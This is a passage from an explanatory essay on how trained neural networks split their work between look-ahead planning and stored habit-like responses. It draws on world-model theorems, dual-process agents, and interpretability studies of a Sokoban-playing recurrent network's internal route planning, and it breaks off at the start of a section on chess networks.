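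A sudden jump in accuracy fits a task in which looking partway along a branch gives no clue about where the branch ends. It doesn't prove that learning inside the network was sudden, since the necessary parts may develop before they affect accuracy. In other tasks, looking partway helps. In the plan-until-habit scheme, one step of look-ahead followed by a stored estimate can improve on the stored estimate alone, and a second step can improve on the first. A network with fairly good stored values might therefore learn to search deeper one step at a time. Whether training can produce a network that searches seems to depend at least as much on the benefit of shallow look-ahead as on the eventual value of deep search.

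Trainers can also teach a difficult computation in stages. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) found that some tasks that are hard to learn directly become learnable if a transformer first works through explicit steps and then learns to do them internally. The paper compares this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose network learned to match the move probabilities produced by a tree search. But a network trained this way can learn to reproduce a search's conclusions without learning to carry out the search.

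### What takes the arbitrator's place

In theories of animal choice, arbitration selects between an existing planner and existing stored responses for each action. Gradient descent does not start with a planner that it can select. It strengthens whatever computation improves the average score over many situations. If a network ends up switching between search and stored responses, training must have built both of them and the mechanism that switches between them.

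Scarce data can discourage a network from storing routes, somewhat as uncertainty counts against stored responses in the variance rule. Suppose a network trains for 10,000 episodes. With 100 mazes, it sees each one 100 times and can learn every route separately. With 10,000 mazes, it sees each one only once and never gets to reuse a stored route. Unlike the variance rule, though, gradient descent responds only to errors on the training mazes and doesn't estimate how uncertain a stored response would be in an unfamiliar one. If training uses the same 100 mazes throughout, the network can perform perfectly in training by memorising them, however badly it would do elsewhere.

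More training could make a network more inclined to plan, even if it makes a rat more habitual. Under the variance rule, a rat plans at first and forms a habit later, because it starts with a working search procedure and needs little data to learn the model. A new network has neither advantage, and the transformers in *The Depth Ceiling* learned a stored heuristic first and learned to plan later, if at all.

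Step penalties partly correspond to the reward an agent gives up by spending time on planning. Many tasks subtract a little reward for every step the agent takes, and discounting has a similar effect. If a network can pause to think, and each pause counts as a step with a penalty of 0.1, three pauses are worthwhile only if they raise the expected reward by more than 0.3. The VPI rule makes the same comparison between the gain from planning and R̄ × τ. The penalty may also encourage planning, because wasted moves reduce the reward too.

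A rat saves time by acting from habit instead of planning, but most networks would not. They act after a forward pass, one run through their layers, which takes the same number of operations whether the network searches or recalls a stored response. Search does occupy weights and layers that could otherwise be used for heuristics. But it occupies them however easy the decision is, so the network saves nothing by not searching when a choice becomes routine. The analogy with animals would hold more closely only if the designer let the network vary how much it computes and penalized it for computing more.

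The evolution of search in animals is also an imperfect guide to whether networks will learn to search. DNA specifies a brain's structure only indirectly, which pushes evolution toward compact procedures, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Hubinger et al. and Vendrov both draw this contrast.

### What a general agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

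The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal along with its history and always responds to the same input in the same way. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

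Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needn't reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it is perfect.

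The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. Suppose an action works with probability 0.72 and the agent will try it nine times. If the agent can aim for exactly six successes or exactly seven, it should aim for seven, which is more likely. If the choice is between seven and eight, it should still aim for seven. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. Its preference for the higher number ends between seven and eight, which gives an estimate of 7.5/10, or 0.75, for the action's probability of success.

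Requiring good performance on every goal is a strong assumption. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent whose action depends only on its current state and goal will break the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. They also show that good performance on goals involving one transition is enough to recover that transition, often more accurately. In the example with depth 101, their bound is about 0.04 instead of 0.07. Richens and colleagues also tested a relaxed version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe.

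Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a model of the environment, but they say explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table copied from a perfect planner would satisfy the theorem's assumptions if it covered every combination of history and goal up to some depth. An outsider could reconstruct the environment by querying the table about many goals, but the table would produce each answer with a single lookup. To search, an agent needs the model in a form it can use while making one decision.

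Even a policy for a single goal contains information about its environment. Suppose someone knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, then learns which policy is optimal for one reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this person gains exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For 100 states and four moves, that is 200 bits, the size of the grid's policy table for one destination.

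## Networks trained to divide work between planning and habit

A designer can build parts of a planner or an arbitrator into an agent and let training determine how the agent uses them. Researchers have built several agents this way, some to explain why animals have habits and others to make simulated robots learn better. Training determines more of the division between planning and habit in some of these agents than in others.

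### Compressing behaviour

A description of English plurals that says "add s" and lists the exceptions is much shorter than a list of every plural, and it also works for new words. The minimum description length principle generalises this idea. It prefers the model that minimises the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model fails to predict. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, apply it to an agent's own behaviour. A default policy, π0, serves as the rule, and a control policy, π, supplies the exceptions. Each is a recurrent network, and the two have the same structure and receive the same inputs. Training maximises:

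E[R] − λ × [L(π0) + L(π|π0)]

E[R] is the expected total reward. The control policy selects every action, so the reward depends directly on it alone.

L(π0) is the description length of the default policy. During training, random noise disturbs the default network's activity, which effectively penalizes the information in its weights. The network therefore tends to keep only distinctions that help it predict what the control policy will do.

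L(π|π0) measures how far the control policy departs from the default. It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the control policy's actions to someone who expects the default policy:

L(π|π0) = Σ π(a) × log₂[π(a) / π0(a)]

The sum is over the available actions and is zero when the two policies are the same. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to save one bit.

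Suppose a cue means that turning right earns a reward of 1 and turning left earns nothing, but the default policy turns right only 10% of the time. Always turning right would take log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 extra bits. If the default stays fixed, the best control policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π0(a) × 2^(reward/λ). With λ = 0.1, it turns right 99% of the time, and with λ = 0.5, only 31% of the time.

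The last term also changes the default policy, pulling it towards the actions the control policy often takes. The default network thus learns habits by copying actions, without storing the rewards they led to.

### What the two networks learn

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to navigate to whichever of two goals a cue indicated. One goal came up more often than the other. The trained agent could reach either, but when the researchers removed the control network and let the default network act, it went only to the more frequent goal, regardless of the cue. Some patients with prefrontal damage make similar mistakes, heading for familiar places instead of the one they were told to find.

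The default network received the goal cue but had learned to ignore it. The researchers confirmed this by adding a layer of adjustable input gates, which showed how much of each input the network used.

The Stroop task gave a similar result. People see a colour word printed in a colour, such as "red" in blue, and must either read the word or name the print colour. Reading is more practised, so people are slow to name the colour when it conflicts with the word. The agent trained on more reading trials than colour-naming trials, and its default network learned to respond to the word alone. On conflicting colour-naming trials, the control network had to depart from the default, so its output was less certain and it took more processing cycles to respond. Given a choice, the agent also preferred blocks of trials with fewer conflicts, as people do.

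Results on the two-step task were much less consistent. With carefully chosen settings, the control policy showed the model-based pattern and the default policy showed the model-free one. Across much of the range of settings that Moskovitz and colleagues tried, the patterns were mixed, and either policy could look mainly model-based, mainly model-free or merely repetitive. People and animals often show mixed patterns too, but the theory allows so many patterns that this match gives it little support.

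Longer training made the agent slower to stop pressing a lever once pressing no longer affected the reward. The default policy had come to favour pressing, and the control policy was penalised for doing anything else. Removing the default network weakened the effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats. If the same mechanism operated in people, those who practised more would form stronger habits, but the human experiments on contingency degradation did not find this.

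Some of these results depend on choices the designers made before training. They built two networks, penalized only one for complexity and let the other determine the final action at every step. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that this split follows from the compression principle, which always describes data as a model plus deviations. That is a reason to build two networks, but the split did not emerge from gradient descent. Training did determine what information each network used. In earlier models of this kind, designers had to withhold information from the habit system, whereas here the default network learned to ignore the goal cue.

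The objective also doesn't require planning. In the navigation task, a control network could store one route map for each of the two goals and look up the next move. In this study's two-step task, the transitions sometimes reversed, but a cue announced each reversal. A network could therefore store a response for each combination of the cue and its estimate of the better second-stage state. The simulations are good evidence that compression can separate simple behaviour from more complicated behaviour, but the complicated behaviour may be just as habitual as the simple behaviour in the sense that devaluation tests measure.

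### Paying for thought with time

Both of these networks run at every step, so relying on the default saves no computation. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an agent that must give up time to think. It moves around a grid of 16 cells with walls and a hidden reward. Each time it finds the reward, it jumps to a random cell and must find its way back. After 20 seconds, the walls and the reward move.

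At each step, a recurrent network with 100 units either moves the agent in one of four directions, which takes 400 milliseconds, or runs a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout, the network draws an action from its policy and uses a learned world model to predict where that action would lead. It repeats this from the predicted cell until it has imagined eight moves or reached the place where it expects the reward. The network then receives the imagined moves as extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the reward. A rollout reduces total time only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average.

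Jensen and colleagues built in the rollout procedure, fixed how long each rollout took and trained the world model to predict locations and rewards. The network had to learn from reward, over 8 million episodes, when to run a rollout, how many to run and how the result should change its next move.

In their preprint, Jensen and colleagues report that the share of the network's steps that were rollouts started at chance, fell below it, rose above it and later declined again. They suggest that rollouts become useful only after the agent has a world model and has learned to use the results. By the end of training, rollouts made up about 30% of the network's steps, or roughly 11% of its time.

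The late decline resembles how rats stop pausing at maze junctions as they become familiar with a maze. The earlier rise has no counterpart in the variance rule. Networks with 60, 80 and 100 units all became more reflexive with practice, and the smaller ones often ran more rollouts. This suggests that rollouts made up for a lack of both experience and capacity.

The agent's rollouts improved its choices. It earned less reward when the researchers prevented rollouts or shuffled their timing while keeping their number the same. In another test, the researchers set how many rollouts the agent ran just after it first found the reward. The more it ran, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to return to the reward. The improvement was much smaller when the network received no information from the rollouts, so extra processing alone could not explain it.

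A rollout that reached the expected reward made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and one that failed made it less likely. The agent therefore looks ahead and evaluates what it foresees. It is less clear whether the agent searches, because Jensen and colleagues did not test whether it remembers and compares rollouts when it runs several in a row. They think it is more likely that each rollout adjusts the policy that generates the next one.

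This arrangement, like learned controller values, avoids the regress that can arise with rules based on the value of perfect information. It also lets the network vary how much it plans from one decision to the next, which learned controller values do not.

### Comparison with human thinking times

Jensen and colleagues gave the same maze task to 94 people. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by allowing for the time spent seeing and pressing a key, based on that person's response times in separate mazes that displayed the best route. People thought longer when they were further from the reward and before the first move of each return journey. The agent ran more rollouts in the same situations.

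The researchers then made the agent follow each person's path and compared its probability of starting a rollout with that person's thinking time. The correlation was 0.186, which was far above chance but accounted for only about 3% of the variation in thinking times. Distance to the reward alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.272. Controlling for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.070. The model therefore captures a little about human thinking beyond the length of the route. People also performed well right after reading the instructions, whereas the agent needed millions of episodes.

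Recordings from rats offer some support for the rollout itself. While a rat stands still in a maze, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path ahead of it. In a reanalysis of 37 sessions, the rat's next move matched the first step of such a sequence 62% of the time when the path led to the reward, and 40% of the time when it did not. The sequence may have changed the rat's choice, or the rat may already have been inclined to go that way. These rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for each reward regardless, so the recordings can't show whether rats weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes.

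A network without a thinking action may delay by making redundant moves instead. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) report in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their network often makes redundant moves at the start of an episode, and makes fewer when it gets extra computation steps.

### Mixing a habit with a goal

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) revives the idea that the more certain system should have more control. Its simulated robot acts on an "intention", a set of four numbers that a network shared by both systems turns into movement. The habitual intention comes directly from what the robot has seen so far. The goal-directed intention also depends on a goal image, which shows the view the robot should end up with. To find this intention, the robot tries out 256 candidates, keeps the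 best 32, generates new candidates from those and repeats the process up to 16 times. A good candidate predicts the present view correctly, predicts a future view that matches the goal image, and stays close to the habitual intention.

Each intention is a probability distribution with a standard deviation, σ, and the robot averages the two. The weight on the habit is:

Weight on habit = (1/σ_habit²) / (1/σ_habit² + 1/σ_goal²)

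The combined intention has a standard deviation of 1/√(1/σ_habit² + 1/σ_goal²), and the search stops early once this falls to 0.05. For example, if σ_habit is 0.06 and σ_goal is 0.09, the combined value is just under 0.05, so the search stops, and the habit has a weight of 0.69. If σ_habit alone is 0.05 or lower, the robot runs only one round of search.

Training determines how precise the habit becomes, but the designers chose the averaging rule, the threshold of 0.05 and the limit of 16 rounds. An earlier version in *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed distribution for the habitual intention, so practice could not make it more precise. That agent learned its habits first and planned for goals afterwards.

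In the 2024 experiments, robots learned to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, where the reward was 1,000 points, compared with 500 at the right exit. With practice, the weight on the habit rose and the robots needed fewer rounds of search. Han and colleagues then reduced the left exit's reward to zero and switched the goal image to the right exit. In the next two trials, robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training shifted significantly towards the right exit, while those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted much less.

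This matches the standard result in rats, but the researchers gave the robot its new goal, so it did not have to work out that the right exit was now the better one. Unlike in the variance rule, uncertainty here means how variable the intention is, so an overtrained robot can have a very precise intention to go to an exit that gives no reward.

Staying close to habit makes planning easier, because the robot doesn't have to consider every possible movement. Robots trained with equal rewards at both exits could pursue goals they had never trained on, such as reaching a place halfway along the maze or seeing as much red as possible. But a robot may be unable to plan a route to places its habits never take it.

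### A planner that waits

The agent in *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) begins with a stored policy, called the actor, and adds planning later. It controls simulated robots using the actor and a learned world model. The planner stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the world model improves. After that, it switches on once the agent's average return has grown by less than 5% over 50,000 steps, and it remains available from then on.

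A further test decides whether the agent carries out a particular plan. The planner searches for a good sequence of eight actions, then simulates that sequence and the actor's own sequence four more times each. The agent takes the first planned action only if:

Average return of plan − average return of actor > 2 × standard deviation of actor's returns

If the plan's simulated returns average 12 and the actor's average 10, the agent follows the plan when the standard deviation of the actor's returns is 0.8, but not when it is 1.2. A plan can look good because the search has found a flaw in the world model. The new simulations and the margin give some protection against this, but none against errors that affect every simulation alike. The test also does not save computation, because the agent has already done the full search before it rejects a plan.

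| Agent | What controls the switch | What training sets | What the designers set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | reward from departing from the default, against its cost in bits | both policies | two networks, λ, and control policy's final say |
| Jensen and colleagues | probability of choosing a rollout | that probability in each situation | rollout procedure and its cost in time |
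| Han and colleagues | relative precision of the two intentions | precision of the habit, and the model used in the search | averaging rule, stopping threshold and limit on search |
| Tran and Yu | stalled returns, then the plan's predicted advantage | actor and world model | both thresholds and the initial delay |

On three tasks that require precise handling of objects, the full agent succeeded 53% of the time after training. Success fell to 32% without the test for accepting plans, and the underlying agent without a planner succeeded 8% of the time. The planner was available for 97% of the steps on these tasks. Since the compulsory delay takes up almost 3% of the 700,000 steps, the planner must have switched on almost as soon as it could. The results therefore support the acceptance test but provide little evidence about the value of waiting for learning to stall.

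Tran and Yu also ran the planned action and the actor's action from identical starting points. The planned action did better in only about 33% of cases overall, and in 42% of the cases where the test score was highest. Over longer runs of 50 steps, selective planning turned 44 of the actor's 1,054 failures into successes and 13 of its 746 successes into failures. Planning without the test turned 25 failures into successes and 31 successes into failures.

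Tran and Yu switch the planner off when they measure task success, so the 53% is the score of a stored policy that learned partly from planned actions. If the reward changed after training, the actor would have to relearn because it has no search, like the rat that relies on cached values.

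## Planning learned by Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box on one target may block the only corridor to another. These dead ends have made the game a common test of planning, including for networks trained without a model of the game or a search procedure.

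Sokoban's rewards favor planning ahead. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 version, the player earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. The player also loses 0.1 for every move, and each step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.97. The median training level takes 30 moves, so at the start the final bonus is worth about 10 × 0.97³⁰ = 4.0. A push that earns 1 now but makes the level unsolvable therefore gives up a bonus worth about four times as much.

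A program generates the levels, each with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Networks usually train on 900,000 of these levels and are then tested on others. The test levels labelled medium and hard are mostly ones that earlier trained networks failed to solve in ten attempts.

### The DRC network

Guez and colleagues introduced the network that most of this research examines, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its internal activity has the same layout as the board. In each of three layers, every square has 32 channels, which the network updates using the activity at that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, which gives it nine layers of computation in sequence. It then carries its activity over to the next move, so it can continue an earlier computation.

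Information in the network spreads mostly from square to square, although a shortcut also passes averages and maximum values across the whole board. This design suits Sokoban, where a push affects only neighbouring squares. But it has no built-in rules for what a push does or how to compare routes.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks on unseen levels of ordinary difficulty:

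| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep network that carries nothing over between moves) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (a network with built-in simulated rollouts) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without the board layout | 5% | 74% |
| Value iteration network (modelled on a planning algorithm) | 12% | 56% |

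The DRC beat both networks with built-in planning machinery. Recurrence alone wasn't enough, since the recurrent network whose memory didn't preserve the board's layout did worse than networks with no memory.

The researchers also varied the number of training levels. When trained on 10,000 levels, the DRC solved 6.5 percentage points fewer unseen levels than training levels. A smaller version, with one layer that runs once per move, had a gap of 33.5 points. The larger network generalised better, even though one might expect it to memorise more, perhaps because it could do more computation before each move. It also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, compared with 18.5% for the smaller network.

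Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their training levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set forms a natural curriculum, in which solving easier levels prepares the network for harder ones. Variety may therefore help a network discover a general procedure, as well as making memorised solutions less useful.

Finally, they made the character controlled by each trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC then solved about 5% more medium levels, while the recurrent network without the board layout did not improve. The DRC therefore met their behavioural standard for planning. But extra time might also help a collection of heuristics that needs several passes to reach a stable answer, so later researchers looked inside the network.

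### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They used probes to predict the direction in which a box will next leave each square. Probes on the second layer had F1 scores between 91 and 93 out of 100 for each of the four directions. Equally small probes on the raw board scored zero for three directions and 31 for the fourth.

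When the researchers drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes through the network, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, a short route first formed through a corridor that the player couldn't use, and a longer one then replaced it. In others, the routes from two boxes first led to the same target, then one of them changed to lead to a different target.

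When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the network found another route. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the old route, perhaps because it treats a complete route as finished. These examples come from levels the researchers designed, so they don't show how often the network repairs its plans.

One test measured how corridor length affected the time the network needed. One box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target sealed the corridor. The network needed no extra time steps to solve at least half the levels when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long. This would be expected if a route had to grow back from the far end before it could affect the first push.

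To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. The agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" (the player will not step here again) to the network's activity at the squares along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. With these edits in the third layer, the agent solved 98.8% of levels by the long route. Equivalent edits to a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time.

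Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of the levels testing the player's route and 4.1% of those testing a box's route. The first figure varied widely between sets of random weights, so almost any disturbance can sometimes divert the player. Leaving out the "never" edits also reduced success much more for the player's route than for a box's. The box experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the edits redirected a plan, despite its lower success rate.

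Another experiment tested whether editing a later step would change an earlier one. The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent, without extra thinking time, always sealed a corridor and failed. They edited the activity at the corridor's entrance to indicate that the player would later walk in. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the first box out of the way and solved the level. The edit substituted for extra thinking time, which would be surprising if the activity represented only the next move.

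Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on 24,000 cases from ordinary hard levels. Editing the direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the player's direction rarely worked, partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

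The box-direction probe also predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. The plan seems to consist mainly of box routes, with the player's path chosen to fit them.

### Training length and the benefit of thinking

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million. They measured how well probes could read plans from each copy, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five extra steps of thinking time. The two measures rose together, but that alone is weak evidence of a link because many abilities improve early in training. The copies that solved more levels with extra time also had plans that improved most during that time, which connects the plans to the benefit more directly.

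Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC for much longer, about 2 billion steps. Six steps of thinking time raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but with more than 16 steps the rate fell slightly. On levels the network solved only with thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. With the extra steps, it made fewer greedy pushes and found longer solutions.

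Most of the benefit from pausing appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It grew slightly until 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The decline looks like habit formation, since the network gains less from a pause as medium levels become easier.

But the experiment measures the benefit of *extra* thinking, which can fall even if the network plans as much as before. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network develops better heuristics for when to think on medium levels and so becomes less short-sighted by default. If it already pauses when it needs to, forcing it to pause helps little.

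The network also had less room to improve later in training. Without extra time, it failed 52% of medium levels after 100 million training steps, but only 23% after 2 billion. If extra time fixed the same share of failures throughout training, its benefit would fall by more than half. The network might also have stored more responses to familiar patterns, as a rat would, but we can't tell from the decline which explanation is right. A closer equivalent of the devaluation test would be to change where a trained network has to push the boxes and check whether its routes change before it can relearn.

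The training histories also differ in how much they repeat. A rat in a conditioning chamber repeats one short sequence hundreds of times. A Sokoban episode lasts at most 120 steps, so 2 billion steps contain at least 16.7 million episodes, or about 18 per training level. The network could have memorised some solutions with that much repetition, but its success on unseen levels shows that it learned something more general. In this setting, planning emerged during training and persisted as training continued.

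### Pacing

The trained network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each move carries a penalty of 0.1. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had noticed that extra computation reduced this behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 such cycles on medium levels to find out whether the cycles give the network time to plan.

Most cycles began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can still ruin the whole level. On hard levels, the researchers compared each step of a cycle with a step at the same time in another level:

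| | During cycles | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1, out of 100) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Improvement in accuracy per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth in plan length per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The network paced in cycles when its plan was poor, and the plan then improved about 60% faster. A poor plan has more room to improve, so this comparison can't show that improvement was the reason for pacing. In a better test, the researchers removed the need for pacing by making the network stand still for six steps first, and about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with forced pauses of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for at least the next 30 steps, so the walking itself had usually contributed nothing.

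The researchers then retrained the network with an additional action, doing nothing. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for doing nothing ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 across training runs. As this penalty fell, the networks replaced many of their wasted moves with doing nothing. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including the steps spent doing nothing, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. A smaller penalty for waiting should have had little effect on accidental cycles, so the change suggests that many of the cycles were a way to wait. Some circling remained, so a minority of cycles may be accidental.

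Training can favour pacing in circles because spoiling a level loses so much reward. In a level of 30 moves, one wasted step loses 0.1 directly and another 0.12 by delaying the final bonus. The total loss of 0.22 is worthwhile if the extra computation raises the chance of finishing by about six percentage points. The network doesn't need to make this calculation, because training makes circling more likely if it tends to come before success.

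If the network weighed the penalty for each pause, one might expect it to wait longer when the penalty was smaller, but it didn't. However, waiting still delayed the bonus, so even the smallest penalty reduced the total loss from a wasted step only from 0.22 to 0.17. The experiment is good evidence that the network waits, but it only weakly tests how the network decides how long to wait. A probe for whether the network was currently in a cycle also performed poorly, with an F1 score of 31. The network may not need a separate mechanism to decide when to wait if an unfinished plan is simply too weak to drive its actions.

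Rats pause less with practice, but the network still paces after 2 billion steps of training. It also had to learn to use pacing as a way to pause, whereas Jensen and colleagues built a thinking action into their maze agent.

### Whether the network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the DRC does not search. They had not found it holding several plans at once or using values to compare them. A probe could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly from activity across the whole board, but this estimate may come from counting the squares on the player's planned path. The thinking time a level required also didn't track the number of positions the A* algorithm had to examine, though this could also be true of a search with different heuristics.

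In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the network's weights and found many more components of a search process. They manually inspected all 96 of its channels and identified 59 that store routes. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, strong activity at a square means that a box there will later go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times without their plans conflicting.

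Erasing what these 59 route channels carried over from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't only due to the number of channels erased.

The network builds a route in stages:

1. Boxes and targets activate the route channels at nearby squares.
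2. The weights between channels copy this activity one square further along, forward from a box or backward from a target. Routes continue straight more readily than they turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from passing through them.
4. Negative activity at a dead end spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another branch can grow.
5. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

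The second and third stages amount to a partial transition model because they encode where a push would take a box and which pushes are impossible, although the network was not trained to predict either. The fourth stage is a form of backtracking. To test it, the researchers took cases where part of a route had faded next to a square with negative activity and made that activity positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative activity also has other uses.

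The researchers tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they cut the connections between the competing channels, both stayed active. So the network can hold two plans at once and select between them. The 2024 study had been unable to find this ability. The pattern of weights behind this competition emerged after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar route channels and extension weights, and most showed the same competition.

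It's less clear what the network compares. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity in the route channels works somewhat like a value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network chooses the route with the strongest activity. But the activity doesn't record a route's length, even though every move reduces the reward. The network usually chooses short routes because they connect first. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

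The network's method for routing a box resembles a search that spreads outwards from a target and accepts the first route to reach the box. Breadth-first search, a textbook search algorithm, finds shortest routes this way without calculating a value for each one. The network is less exact, because it can also select a route for its stronger activity, but it still generates alternatives, rejects those that fail and chooses among the rest. The 2025 evidence therefore makes search the better description of how the network plans a single box's route.

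The evidence that the network plans whole solutions is weaker. Solving a hard level requires moving the boxes in a workable order, and the 2025 analysis doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level can also change which plan the network follows. The network may search for routes and rely on heuristics to order them.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the DRC a mesa-optimiser whose objective is to connect boxes to targets. This label is reasonable if a preference spread across many weights counts as an objective represented inside the network. The experiments above edit routes and the competition between them, but do not show whether anyone could edit the objective itself.

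### What the ResNet and larger boards reveal

The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 carries no activity from one step to the next, so it must compute any plan afresh before every move, but it still seems to form one. A probe on all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5, close to the DRC's 86.4, and still predicted moves well 50 steps ahead. The plan improved through the early and middle layers rather than over successive steps. The researchers consider this a causal plan, but their detailed results for the ResNet cover only prediction.

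If the ResNet does act on this plan, recurrence is not necessary for long-range planning. Enough layers in sequence can do part of the same job. But the ResNet can't benefit from extra thinking time, whether it stands still or paces, because it only repeats the same computations. Although it has more than twice as many weights as the DRC, it solved 59.4% of medium levels after 2 billion steps, compared with the DRC's 76.6%. On ordinary levels the gap was only 1.4 points. Recurrence therefore seems to matter most on harder levels, where forming a plan may take longer than one move.

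The smallest DRC has one layer that runs once per move. It carries its activity over from one move to the next, paces back and forth, and improves its plans when given extra time, but its plans are reliable only over short distances. Both recurrence and the amount of computation before each move affect how far ahead a network can plan.

The DRC is also limited by board size. Its final layers accept only boards of the size it trained on, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with small probes that read the next move from the recurrent layers. The modified network solved some levels three or four times as large in area as its training boards. On zig-zag levels, where the player must push boxes along a winding but straightforward path, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on boards 16 by 16 or larger, however long it had to think.

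An ordinary search program would need more time on a 16-by-16 board but would not fail because of the board's size. The 2025 analysis found that the network failed because the activity representing a route fades as it spreads. Training had made the weights strong enough for small boards, where a target is never far away. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags of up to 25 by 25 squares with no further training. With a larger multiplier on a 40-by-40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere became chaotic. The learned procedure works well beyond the training levels, but its range still depended on the distances in those levels.

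## Look-ahead and stored preferences in chess networks

The Sokoban networks learned from reward alone, with no planner to copy. In contrast, the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, learns to reproduce the results of a tree search on each position in a single forward pass. It might do this by storing responses to familiar kinds of position, by looking ahead internally, or by doing both.

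### Learning from a search

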